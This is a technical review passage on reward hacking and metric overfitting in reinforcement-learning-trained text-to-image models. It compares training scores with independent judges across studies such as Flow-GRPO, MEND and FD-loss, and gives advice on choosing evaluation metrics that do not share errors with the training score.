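Wang and colleagues measured the damage by dividing a model's HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores by the original model's and averaging the three ratios into a composite score. A composite of 1.00 means no change on average. DanceGRPO, in the table's last two rows, is a method similar to Flow-GRPO.

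| Model and method | Trained on | Training score | Composite | Composite with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | Text accuracy | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text accuracy | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

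GRPO-Guard reached almost the same training scores, or slightly higher ones, with less damage. In a small human test with 100 image pairs on the GenEval and text tasks, evaluators clearly preferred its images, both for quality and overall.

The direction of a change in the composite is more informative than its size. ImageReward has no natural zero and can be negative, so dividing a change in it by the original model's score gives an arbitrary percentage. In the PickScore run, ImageReward's rise from 1.06 to 1.40 counts as a gain of 32 percent, and UnifiedReward's rise from 3.31 to 3.46 as 5 percent. Wang and colleagues call the composite a gold score, but unlike the gold score in the language-model experiments described earlier, it isn't correct by definition.

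In the PickScore run, the composite score rose by 16 percent, but the generated faces were nearly identical across starting noises and the bodies had distorted proportions. The damage was easier to see in the text runs, where lettering filled more and more of the picture as training went on, until the scene around it had almost disappeared.

### MEND on DrawBench

*MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that gets similar gains from far less training. The method shifts each generated image slightly in the direction that most raises its score. The shifted image becomes a training target only if the gain exceeds a threshold proportional to the square of the distance moved. Images already in roughly the top quarter for their prompt stay as they are. The method does not penalize drift from the original model.

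The team compared its models with two others on 200 DrawBench prompts, with five images per prompt. Diversity is the average visual distance between images made for the same prompt, measured by a network called DreamSim.

| Model | Trained on | Updates | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Nothing | 0 | 22.35 | 0.280 | 2.72 | 0.83 | 0.283 | 5.39 | 0.325 |
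| Flow-GRPO | PickScore | about 4,000 | 23.52 | 0.316 | 7.04 | 1.27 | 0.280 | 5.90 | 0.202 |
| DiffusionNFT | Five scores | 1,700 | 23.82 | 0.331 | 7.50 | 1.49 | 0.292 | 6.02 | 0.130 |
| MEND | PickScore | 100 | 23.70 | 0.319 | 7.15 | 1.32 | 0.291 | 5.88 | 0.144 |
| MEND | PickScore, HPSv2.1, CLIPScore | 300 | 23.89 | 0.344 | 5.87 | 1.28 | 0.300 | 5.92 | – |

Two of the models were trained on PickScore alone, so the other five scores in the table are outside evidence. All of them improved except Flow-GRPO's CLIPScore, which fell from 0.283 to 0.280. MEND had mixed results on two scores that the table omits. Saini and colleagues measured 0.74 on GenEval, above the 0.63 that Liu and colleagues report for the original model. Text accuracy was 0.53, below the original's 0.59, so training on general preference may have reduced the model's ability to render text.

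In the last row, as the argument against circular evaluation predicts, MEND's three-score model beats DiffusionNFT on the scores MEND was trained on (PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore) but trails it on those MEND was not trained on (HPSv3, ImageReward and the aesthetic score). Saini and colleagues do not list the five scores used to train DiffusionNFT, so their table doesn't show which scores are independent of DiffusionNFT's training.

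### Two guidance scales in opposite order

The training score can also mislead when someone chooses sampling settings. Saini and colleagues scored the same PickScore-trained model at guidance scales of 1 and 4.5.

| Model | Guidance scale | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 20.58 | −6.44 | −0.52 | 0.239 | 5.14 |
| Original | 4.5 | 22.35 | 2.72 | 0.83 | 0.283 | 5.39 |
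| Trained on PickScore | 1 | 24.03 | 3.71 | 1.13 | 0.273 | 6.24 |
| Trained on PickScore | 4.5 | 23.70 | 7.15 | 1.32 | 0.291 | 5.88 |

Before training, every score is higher at a guidance scale of 4.5 than at the lower scale. After training, PickScore is 0.33 points higher at the lower scale, which by its formula corresponds to those images winning about 58 percent of comparisons. The aesthetic score is the only other score that is higher at the lower scale. HPSv3 is still much higher at 4.5, as are ImageReward and CLIPScore.

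The likely reason is that the team trained the model at a guidance scale of 1, where it had the most opportunity to learn whatever PickScore rewards. No human raters compared the two settings, so PickScore's ranking could still be correct. But PickScore ranked the settings in the same order as the other scores until the model was trained to raise it, which is a good reason to trust it less here.

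### One run for each training score

In its most systematic comparison, *MEND* trains the same model five times, each time on a different score, and evaluates every result with all the scores. These results are for a guidance scale of 1 after 100 updates (90 for HPSv3). The second row gives the original model at its usual guidance scale.

| Trained on | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
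|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, guidance 1 | 20.58 | 0.207 | −6.44 | −0.52 | 0.239 | 0.578 |
| Nothing, guidance 4.5 | 22.35 | 0.280 | 2.72 | 0.83 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| PickScore | **24.03** | 0.301 | 3.71 | 1.13 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| HPSv2.1 | 23.06 | **0.360** | 7.12 | 1.21 | 0.268 | 0.181 |
| HPSv3 | 22.28 | 0.304 | **8.75** | 0.83 | 0.266 | 0.310 |
| ImageReward | 22.33 | 0.303 | 4.78 | **1.51** | 0.266 | 0.181 |
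| CLIPScore | 22.27 | 0.268 | 1.15 | 0.98 | **0.314** | 0.287 |

Each score is highest for the model trained on it, so a developer could make any of the five models look best by choosing which score to report.

Every outside score also rose compared with the first row, but that row is an easy baseline for judging general improvement, because SD3.5-M makes poor images at that setting. Training on HPSv3, ImageReward or CLIPScore left PickScore slightly lower than in the second row, where only the guidance scale was raised. The trained models are still faster to sample, because a guidance scale of 1 needs only one prediction per step instead of two.

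A fairer comparison uses the same guidance scale before and after training. Saini and colleagues ran four of the models, all except the one trained on HPSv3, at a guidance scale of 4.5. Every outside score was then higher than the original model's, though sometimes only slightly. For instance, the ImageReward-trained model had a PickScore of 22.41 and a CLIPScore of 0.284, compared with 22.35 and 0.283 for the original. Diversity had fallen by 43 to 56 percent.

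### Flow-Map GRPO

Outside scores also rose when Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Flow-Map GRPO*, trained two much faster models, MeanFlow and sCM, which produce a picture in a few large steps. These models are deterministic, and their steps are too long for Flow-GRPO's way of adding noise. The researchers instead move each partly finished picture forward to a cleaner stage and then add noise to bring it back.

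| Model | Trained on | Training score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow | Nothing | – | 5.54 | 4.17 | 0.39 | 2.72 |
| MeanFlow | PickScore | 20.98 → 23.08 | 6.15 | 4.08 | 1.14 | 3.20 |
| MeanFlow | GenEval | 0.50 → 0.85 | 5.39 | 3.21 | 0.64 | 2.87 |
| sCM | Nothing | – | 5.47 | 3.75 | 0.58 | 2.67 |
| sCM | PickScore | 20.35 → 23.48 | 6.04 | 4.23 | 1.26 | 3.34 |
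| sCM | GenEval | 0.45 → 0.80 | 5.24 | 3.89 | 0.65 | 3.08 |

PickScore training raised all four outside scores for sCM and three of the four for MeanFlow. The exception was DeQA, which measures damage to the image rather than preference and fell slightly for MeanFlow. Gains in the preference scores therefore do not guarantee cleaner images. GenEval training also gave mixed results, including a large drop in DeQA for MeanFlow.

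Li and colleagues ran each experiment with only one training seed and did not measure diversity in their comparison. Given the results from Flow-GRPO and MEND, the lack of a diversity measure is a serious gap for the PickScore runs.

### Why variety disappears

Most of these training scores are computed on one image at a time, so a model maximizes its average by always generating its highest-scoring image for a prompt.

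In the ideal case, training with a drift penalty multiplies the original probability of each image by exp(score / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 22 percent of a model's pictures for a prompt are watercolours, which score 0.15 lower than the rest. Their share falls to about 17 percent with β = 0.5, to 1.4 percent with β = 0.05, and to zero without a penalty, although people might hardly notice a difference of 0.15.

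Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents the collapse and maintains diversity. But *MEND* later measured a diversity of 0.202 on DrawBench for Flow-GRPO's PickScore model, which was trained with the penalty. That is 38 percent below the original model. MEND's own PickScore model, trained without a penalty, is 56 percent below. The penalty probably helped, though the two training methods also differ in other ways.

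MEND's safeguards also preserve some diversity but lower PickScore. In a smaller experiment, Saini and colleagues removed the distance penalty and shifted every image below the cap. PickScore rose from 23.10 to 23.45, but diversity fell from 0.297 to 0.260.

Diversity can fall because a model has improved. If the original model often gets a prompt wrong, a better model will produce fewer kinds of picture because it makes fewer kinds of mistake. Near-identical faces are still a fault, however. The preference models' demographic biases, described earlier, also make some groups more likely than others to be missing from the pictures.

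### Selecting images with different scorers

Developers can run into the same problem without training anything. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025, a different team from HPSv3's) searched for starting noise that gives high-scoring images. In the simplest version, FLUX.1-dev made 96 images per DrawBench prompt, and a scorer picked the best. The last column gives a grade out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used to pick the images.

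| Selected by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other score but raised Gemini's grade. Selecting by average rank came second on each of the three scores but got the best grade, which is expected if the three scorers make partly different mistakes. The grade is only moderate evidence, because *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* found that Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with people's overall judgments less well than ImageReward did.

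Outside scores fell only slightly, with CLIPScore down about 3 percent. Ma and colleagues point out that selection leaves the network unchanged, so every picture is still one the original model could have made. But selection can reduce variety. When the team selected ImageNet pictures by how confidently a classifier recognised the class, the Inception Score rose, but the pictures became more alike as the search continued, which tends to worsen FID. They call this verifier hacking. Searching only near the first starting noise reduced the problem, because it limited the search's ability to find the images the classifier scored highest.

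In part of the same study, the researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion XL already fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic and selected its images by average rank on the aesthetic score, CLIPScore and PickScore. They reported only those three scores, with no independent one. PickScore rose from 22.54 to 23.54, which shows that the search worked but not how much the images improved.

Riise and colleagues repeated the selection experiment with Infinity-2B, which generates an image at increasingly fine scales. Choosing the image with the highest aesthetic score from 390 candidates raised that score from 6.06 to 7.19, but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67 and ImageReward from 0.94 to 0.87. They also tried different scorers on T2I-CompBench++, using each to pick the best of 195 images and grading the selected images with the benchmark's own tools.

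| Selected by | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

The researchers used a version of LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, fine-tuned to judge how well an image matches its prompt. It was by far the best at choosing images with the right spatial relations, where ImageReward and CLIPScore gave almost no improvement. Selecting for beauty improved none of the five skills. A scorer can therefore produce a large real gain on one skill and none on another, however many images it has to choose from.

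ImageReward's narrow lead on colour, shape and texture may come partly from errors it shares with the grader. Ma and colleagues note that T2I-CompBench grades these attributes with BLIP-VQA, and ImageReward is also built on BLIP. The large gain from selecting by ImageReward over not selecting at all is harder to explain by shared errors, since selecting by LLaVA-OneVision gave nearly as large a gain.

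### Training directly on FID

FID was long thought impractical as a training score because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, and a training step can process only about a thousand. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit with a method called FD-loss. The method stores the embeddings of recently generated images in a queue, or keeps running averages of their statistics, and computes the Fréchet distance from these. It then adjusts the network using only the newest batch of images. Computing the distance from that batch alone made the generators worse.

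A generator trained in this way on ImageNet reached an FID of 0.72. ImageNet's own validation photographs have a worse FID, 1.68, against the same training images, yet people can still tell the generated pictures from photographs. Most of the 0.72 may be sampling error, because the estimator bias described earlier averaged 0.63 for 50,000 images from other ImageNet generators.

To expose the difference, Yang and colleagues propose a ratio that they compute in several feature spaces:

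FDr = distance of generated images from the training set / distance of validation photographs from the training set.

A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as unseen photographs are. For Inception features, the ratio is 0.72 / 1.68, or 0.43. The best average ratio over six networks' features after FD-loss training is 1.89. The ratio puts distances of very different sizes on a common scale, but a developer can also train on the features it uses, so only feature spaces left out of training provide an outside check.

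Yang and colleagues found that training on the metric improved visual quality whichever network's features they used, across several generators and model sizes. One generator, designed to work in many steps, produced poor images when run in a single step, with an FID of about 290. After FD-loss training, its single-step FID fell to 0.72. Exploiting Inception's blind spots at random could hardly have turned such poor images into convincing ones. Training on newer networks' features produced better-looking images than training on Inception features, even though their FID was often worse.

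*AdvFD* (August 2026) shows that adding visible noise to images can improve their FID, in one case from 3.31 to 2.56. In another run, the distance based on Inception embeddings fell by 29.4 percent while the one based on CLIP embeddings rose by 8.5 percent.

These experiments mostly use ImageNet models, which take a class label instead of a prompt, although Yang and colleagues also applied FD-loss to a text-conditioned generator. FID poses a further risk for text-to-image models because it is computed without the prompt.

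### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Longer training usually widens the gap, but when it starts to do harm varies greatly. Saini and colleagues looked for the last update before any outside score fell clearly below its earlier best on 64 new prompts. The PickScore run showed no such decline within 100 updates. In the HPSv2.1 run, the training score had reached 0.358 by that point and rose only to 0.360 afterwards, so stopping there would have sacrificed almost none of it. The ImageReward run had reached just 1.17 and went on to 1.51, so much of its final score came after another metric had begun to fall. When the team extended the HPSv2.1 run to 200 updates, HPSv2.1 kept rising while HPSv3 fell.

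A drift penalty narrows the gap between the training score and other scores but slows training. Liu and colleagues report that stopping an unpenalised run early is not equivalent, because the penalised run eventually reaches the same high score without losing image quality. MEND's cap and distance penalty are less dependable in the long run. In a one-dimensional simulation with a deliberately faulty score, these safeguards held the samples in place for 15 rounds. The samples then began to follow the fault, and by round 18 they had drifted further than in training without safeguards.

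The quality of the training score probably matters most. Saini and colleagues trained a model on the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, and the model went wrong almost at once. The table shows results for its run of 200 updates and for a PickScore run with the same budget.

| Trained on | Updates | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
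| Nothing | 0 | 5.16 | 20.62 | −0.49 | 0.239 | 0.568 |
| Aesthetic score | 50 | 8.84 | 19.90 | −0.84 | 0.155 | 0.200 |
| Aesthetic score | 200 | 9.66 | 18.43 | −1.56 | 0.099 | 0.192 |
| PickScore | 50 | 6.15 | 23.15 | 0.81 | 0.262 | 0.271 |
| PickScore | 200 | 6.22 | 23.78 | 1.04 | 0.270 | 0.238 |

More than half of the total drop in CLIPScore occurred in the first 50 training updates on the aesthetic score. PickScore measures prompt match as well as beauty, and four times as much training on it did not visibly worsen the other scores, although diversity kept falling.

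Adding a broader score to a narrow one can also help. When Li and colleagues trained sCM on text accuracy alone, accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.89 and ImageReward fell from 0.58 to 0.35. In another run, they gave PickScore a weight of 30 percent on prompts for images with text and used it alone on the others. Accuracy still reached 0.86, and ImageReward rose to 0.97. The ImageReward result may overstate the benefit of the mixture, because PickScore and ImageReward were both trained on human preferences and could reward some of the same faults.

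## How different the judge has to be

A model trained on PickScore can gain on ImageReward by exploiting an error that both scores make, even though different teams built them on different networks. A new name therefore doesn't make a judge independent. What matters is how much the judge has in common with the training. Suppose a developer trains an image model to raise its PickScore. The possible overlaps, from closest to most distant, are:

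1. The same weights: the judge is PickScore again.
2. The same architecture and data: the judge is a larger or smaller version of PickScore that learned from the same choices.
3. The same backbone: the judge is HPSv2, which also began as CLIP.
4. The same preference data: the judge is a different kind of network that learned from the Pick-a-Pic choices.
5. The same encoder inside the generator: the judge uses CLIP, and the image model reads its prompts with CLIP's text encoder.
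6. The same model in preparing the data: the judge is the vision-language model that captioned or filtered the image model's training pictures.
7. No known overlap.

This order is only a rough guide to how much a judge will overstate an improvement.

### The same weights or the same training data

The clearest measurements come from 3D modelling. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that made 3D objects from 153 captions. It rendered each object from random angles and adjusted the shape and colours until an image-text model rated the views as highly similar to the caption. The researchers ran this process separately with three such models. Two were versions of CLIP, B/32 and B/16, which were trained on the same captioned images and differ mainly in how finely they divide a picture. The third, LiT, was trained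 by the same procedure on a separate collection of 3.6 billion images.

The team then graded the objects with all three models, from a camera angle not used in the optimisation. The table gives R-precision, the caption-ranking measure described earlier, in percent.

| Pictures | Judge: CLIP B/32 | Judge: CLIP B/16 | Judge: LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| Objects optimised with CLIP B/32 | **86.6** | 74.2 | 42.8 |
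| Objects optimised with CLIP B/16 | 59.8 | **93.5** | 35.6 |
| Objects optimised with LiT | 59.5 | 66.7 | **88.9** |

In the bold figures, the judge has the same weights as the model used for optimisation. Each is higher than the same judge's figure for real photographs, and Jain and colleagues treat them as signs of overfitting. For objects optimised with CLIP B/16, the score falls from 93.5 to 59.8 with the other CLIP as judge and to 35.6 with LiT. Switching to the other CLIP therefore removed much of the inflation, but probably not all of it. LiT's scores may be low partly because it is designed for sharper pictures than CLIP is, and the renderings were small.

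Shared data may also have affected the ranking. CLIP B/16 scored the objects optimised with CLIP B/32 higher than those optimised with LiT, 74.2 to 66.7. On visual inspection, the researchers found LiT's objects the most detailed and CLIP B/32's too smooth and simple.

In *DreamFusion*, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) made 3D objects with guidance from the image generator Imagen instead of CLIP. They still used CLIP as the judge, which they said gave an unfair advantage to rival methods that used CLIP in training. With CLIP B/32 as the judge, their own improved version of Dream Fields, optimised with CLIP B/16, scored 78.6, above both DreamFusion (75.1) and real photographs (77.1). When they removed the colours and scored only the shapes, Dream Fields fell to 1.3, close to chance, while DreamFusion scored 42.5. CLIP had apparently matched the Dream Fields objects to their captions by the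 colours painted on nearly meaningless shapes.

This second test somewhat favours DreamFusion, whose training included colourless views. But CLIP was the judge throughout, which shows that changing a judge's input can expose a fault even when no unrelated judge is available.

### The same preference data

A generator can learn from the human choices used to train PickScore without PickScore scoring its images. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of images, making the image people chose more likely and the one they rejected less likely. In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) adapted DPO to models that produce an image in a few steps. They trained two fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of those choices, then reported how often the trained models beat the originals on PickScore and on an aesthetic score.

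PickScore was trained on choices collected by the same app, so any habit of the app's users could influence both the generator and the judge. If users favoured a certain style of portrait, for instance, the generator would learn to draw it and PickScore would give it higher scores, on new prompts as well as old ones. Comparisons between FestDPO and its rivals are less affected because all the methods used the same choices, but PickScore may still give an advantage to whichever method copied the users' habits most closely. The human study, in which FestDPO also received the highest ratings, is therefore stronger evidence, although it covered only 80 prompts.

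### Shared encoders, captioners and filters

Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads its prompts with CLIP's text encoder. Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* that this biases a CLIP judge towards Stable Diffusion's images. On COCO captions, Stable Diffusion's images scored 92.78 on a CLIP-based R-precision, while the real photographs scored 83.54. An object detector ranked them the other way round, finding the requested objects in 91 percent of the photographs and 81 percent of the generated images.

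The researchers did not test their explanation, and the generated images may have scored well simply because they showed little beyond what the captions mentioned. If the bias exists, it matters most when an evaluator compares Stable Diffusion with a generator that uses a different text encoder, such as Imagen. Two versions of Stable Diffusion would probably benefit about equally.

The main experiment in the same study shows how a more distant overlap could arise. Segalis and colleagues used PaLI, a model that describes pictures, to write new captions for ten million photographs, and trained Stable Diffusion further on the results. If a captioner calls turquoise "green", a generator trained on its captions would learn to draw turquoise when the prompt asks for green, and the same captioner, used as a judge, would mark the picture correct. The team avoided this problem by using other metrics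 and human raters. On COCO captions, the raters accepted 48.1 percent of images, up from 29.3 percent before the extra training. CLIP-based R-precision rose by only one point, though after a shorter training run.

Filtering the training data can create a similar link between a model and its judge. The photographs used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 had to reach a minimum score from an aesthetic predictor, and many papers report scores from this kind of predictor as evidence of beauty.

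### Malformed objects in the Janus-Pro study

Scores with little in common can still overlook the same fault. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images, with four different rewards: HPSv2; the object detector Grounding DINO; the two combined; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether an image matches its prompt. They tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps.

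Each reward mainly raised the scores most like it. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the two measures of prompt match, Grounding DINO and ORM. The scores in the HPSv2 run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, which rates damage to the image. The combined reward gave steadier but moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any of the four settings.

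HPSv2 training produced images with oversaturated colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes centred on the requested objects. All four settings produced malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether existing scores penalise such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair came from the same prompt, and only one had a visible fault. In the table, accuracy counts a tie as half a correct answer.

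| Score | Sound image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually be right between 43 and 57 percent of the time, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic score tended to be higher for the faulty image. UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in almost half of the pairs but was right in 78 percent of the others. ImageReward also detected a fair number of the faults.

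Three models often failed to penalise malformed pictures: HPSv2, which is based on CLIP; ORM, a vision-language model; and Grounding DINO, an object detector. An evaluator could reasonably have treated any one of them as independent of the others.

The study is less clear about whether training caused the malformed objects, because Janus-Pro may have drawn many of them before training. GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, also graded the models' images for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. The overall grade for the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro rose in all four settings. For the seven-billion-parameter version, HPSv2 training lowered the overall grade from 0.469 to 0.451 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475.

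Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, a score for this fault. They asked the public vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the image contains unrealistic flaws and used the probability of "no" as the score. A program refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model examined the wrong answers the question had produced and proposed new versions, and the program kept those that worked best.

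ArtifactReward was right on 80 percent of the pairs, but that figure would be too high if the program refined the question on the same pictures. When the team added it to each of the four rewards, GPT-4o's realism grade rose every time. For HPSv2 and the smaller model, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while beauty fell from 0.612 to 0.547. ArtifactReward can't serve as an independent judge of these new models because it was part of their training.

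### Shared tastes among preference models

Preference models can also agree on something people don't want. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined nine scores on inpainting in *Follow-Your-Preference++*. For each prompt, they ranked 16 candidate images by one of the scores, then used DPO to train a model on the best and worst.

When HPSv2 did the ranking, the HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores kept rising with more data, but GPT-4's grades fell markedly in the later stages. An evaluator who saw only the first four scores would have thought there was strong evidence of improvement. GPT-4 could be wrong, but it matched volunteers' choices on 86 percent of 500 pairs, compared with 77 to 82 percent for the other four.

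Judges built on the same backbone can still prefer different images. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from CLIP, but training on HPSv2's rankings produced brighter, busier and more colourful images than training on PickScore's. With the inpainting model BrushNet, GPT-4's colour ratings were 81.3 for HPSv2 and 70.6 for PickScore. The gap was smaller with FLUX.1 Fill, another inpainting model, at 71.0 and 69.8.

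Yuan and colleagues trace the difference to the human choices used to train each score. In 1,000 pairs from HPSv2's training data, GPT-4 rated the winning image's colour 4.1 points higher on average than the losing image's. In 1,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the average gap was −0.2. The first result explains HPSv2's preference for vivid colour well. The second is weaker support for the team's claim that PickScore prefers muted colour, because a gap so close to zero suggests no preference either way.

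Gains on one preference score carry over only partly to others. In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) trained small networks to predict an image's HPSv2 score from the prompt and the starting noise. For each of 100 prompts, they picked the most promising of 100 starting noises and compared the resulting Stable Diffusion XL image with an ordinary one. With the best of their three predictors, the chosen image scored higher on HPSv3 for 61 prompts, on HPSv2 for 58, on PickScore for 56 and on ImageReward for only 43.

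The chosen image won on all four scores for just 16 prompts. About 9 would be expected if wins on the different scores were unrelated, so the scores agree more than chance but far from completely. The selection had only a weak effect, and even 58 wins out of 100 could be luck. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how loosely these scores agree than of how well a large improvement would transfer.

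### Independence without accuracy

A judge must be independent of the training score and also able to detect the quality that the evaluator wants to measure. DeQA has no obvious connection to Grounding DINO, but it did no better than guessing on the 202 pairs, so it could not show whether training on Grounding DINO had produced malformed objects.

Averaging several judges reduces their random errors but not the errors they share with the training score. In the earlier best-of-100 calculation, selection raised quality by 1.77. A judge whose errors have a 0.5 correlation with the training score's would overstate that gain by 0.89, and so would the average of ten such judges. Replacing five of the ten with judges whose errors are uncorrelated with the training score's would halve the overstatement.

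Yuan and colleagues tested an ensemble as a training score, averaging each image's rank across the nine scoring models. The models trained on the ensemble came second in three of the four comparisons graded by GPT-4 and sixth in the other. PickScore alone worked best for BrushNet and HPSv2 alone for FLUX.1 Fill, so the ensemble is mainly useful when nobody knows in advance which score suits a model. Removing VQAScore from the ensemble raised GPT-4's grade for the FLUX model from 87.6 to 89.0, which shows that a poor member can make an ensemble worse. Yuan and colleagues conclude that training can still exploit biases that the ensemble's members share.

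A large vision-language model often has no known link to the training score, though companies rarely disclose enough about their training data to rule one out. It also makes the perceptual mistakes described earlier, and its answers depend on how the evaluator presents the images. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on 70.8 percent of the MMRB2 pairs when it saw both images together. When it rated them separately, it agreed on 62.1 percent, counting ties as half.

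An overall grade can also hide which qualities improved. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, ensemble training raised GPT-4's grade for BrushNet by 3.7 points out of 100. Beauty accounted for 3.2 of those points and structure for almost none.

Human raters can make the same errors as the training score too. Raters similar to Pick-a-Pic's users will probably have similar tastes. That is appropriate for testing whether such users like the images, but it is a problem for testing whether the images match their prompts, because raters may prefer an attractive picture that gets the prompt wrong. Clear instructions reduce this risk. Segalis and colleagues told their raters to accept only images that strictly followed the prompt and had no major deformities.

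Human studies are also often small. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, 30 annotators each chose the best of four images for 20 prompts, and the paper's own method won 44.8 percent of the votes, plus or minus about four points. That is roughly the margin for 600 independent votes, but these votes cover only 20 prompts, and a different 20 could easily change the result by more than four points.

### Measuring the overlap

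Evaluators can measure overlap directly by checking whether two judges make the same mistakes on images that people have rated. They need several images for each prompt and several human ratings for each image. The procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract each prompt's average from the human ratings and from both judges' scores, because scores for different prompts are often not comparable.
2. For each judge, fit a line that predicts its score from the average human rating. The judge's error on an image is its actual score minus the predicted one.
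3. Calculate the correlation between the two judges' errors across all the images.

If one of the two metrics is the training score, a correlation near 0 between them suggests that the other is a suitable independent judge, provided it is also accurate. If the correlation is near 1, the other metric adds almost no information beyond the training score.

Noise in the human ratings makes judges look more alike than they are, because the procedure measures both judges' errors against the same imperfect ratings. If two judges have unrelated errors that vary as much as quality does, and one person's ratings are equally noisy, the measured correlation between the judges' errors will be about 0.33 instead of 0. Averaging ten people's ratings reduces it to about 0.08.

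When one image in each pair is faulty, the evaluator can count how often both judges score it higher. In the Janus-Pro study, HPSv2 did so in 94 of the 202 pairs and ImageReward in 62. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 29 pairs, so a count of 50 would indicate considerable overlap. The published totals don't include the number of pairs that both got wrong.

The choice of images matters as much as the calculation. Two judges that both fail to detect malformed hands may seem to make unrelated errors on pictures where every hand is well formed, but both will overrate a picture of a hand with six fingers. The test set should therefore include images from the trained model, ideally from several stages of training, as well as from the original model.

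## Choosing and reporting a set of metrics

An evaluator first decides which questions a comparison should answer, then picks a metric for each one. The last column of the table applies no matter how accurate the metric is on ordinary images.

| Question | Suitable metric | Images needed per model | Main way it misleads | Must not be the judge if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt asks for? | Soft-TIFA or another question list, answered by a recent vision-language model | At least one for each of several hundred prompts | Errors on counts and positions, and drift as image models change | the same vision-language model supplied rewards, captions or selections |
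| Is the main subject there? | CLIPScore | At least one for each of several hundred prompts | Ignores word order, most counts and the end of long prompts | CLIP guided the training or picked the images |
| Which image do people prefer? | Blind human votes, or a vision-language model that sees both images | About 780 pairs to detect a 55% win rate | Attractive images can beat faithful ones | training used its scores or the human choices it learned from |
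| Are objects well formed? | Human raters, or a question written for that fault | Several hundred | General quality scores miss extra limbs and fingers | training used the same question as a penalty |
| Do repeated runs give different pictures? | Average DreamSim distance between correct images for one prompt | Five or more for each of 100 or more prompts | Counts mistakes as variety if wrong images stay in | training rewarded this distance |
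| Does the set resemble real pictures? | Bias-corrected Fréchet distance, preferably with a network not trained on ImageNet | 10,000 with second-order VALE, 50,000 with plain FID | Ignores the prompt and depends on the reference set | training or tuning lowered a distance based on the same features |

### What papers and laboratories report in late 2026

Ban and colleagues observe in their paper on Arena-T2I Hard that studies of reinforcement learning for image models typically report progress on the kind of reward used in training, or on a benchmark for the same skill.

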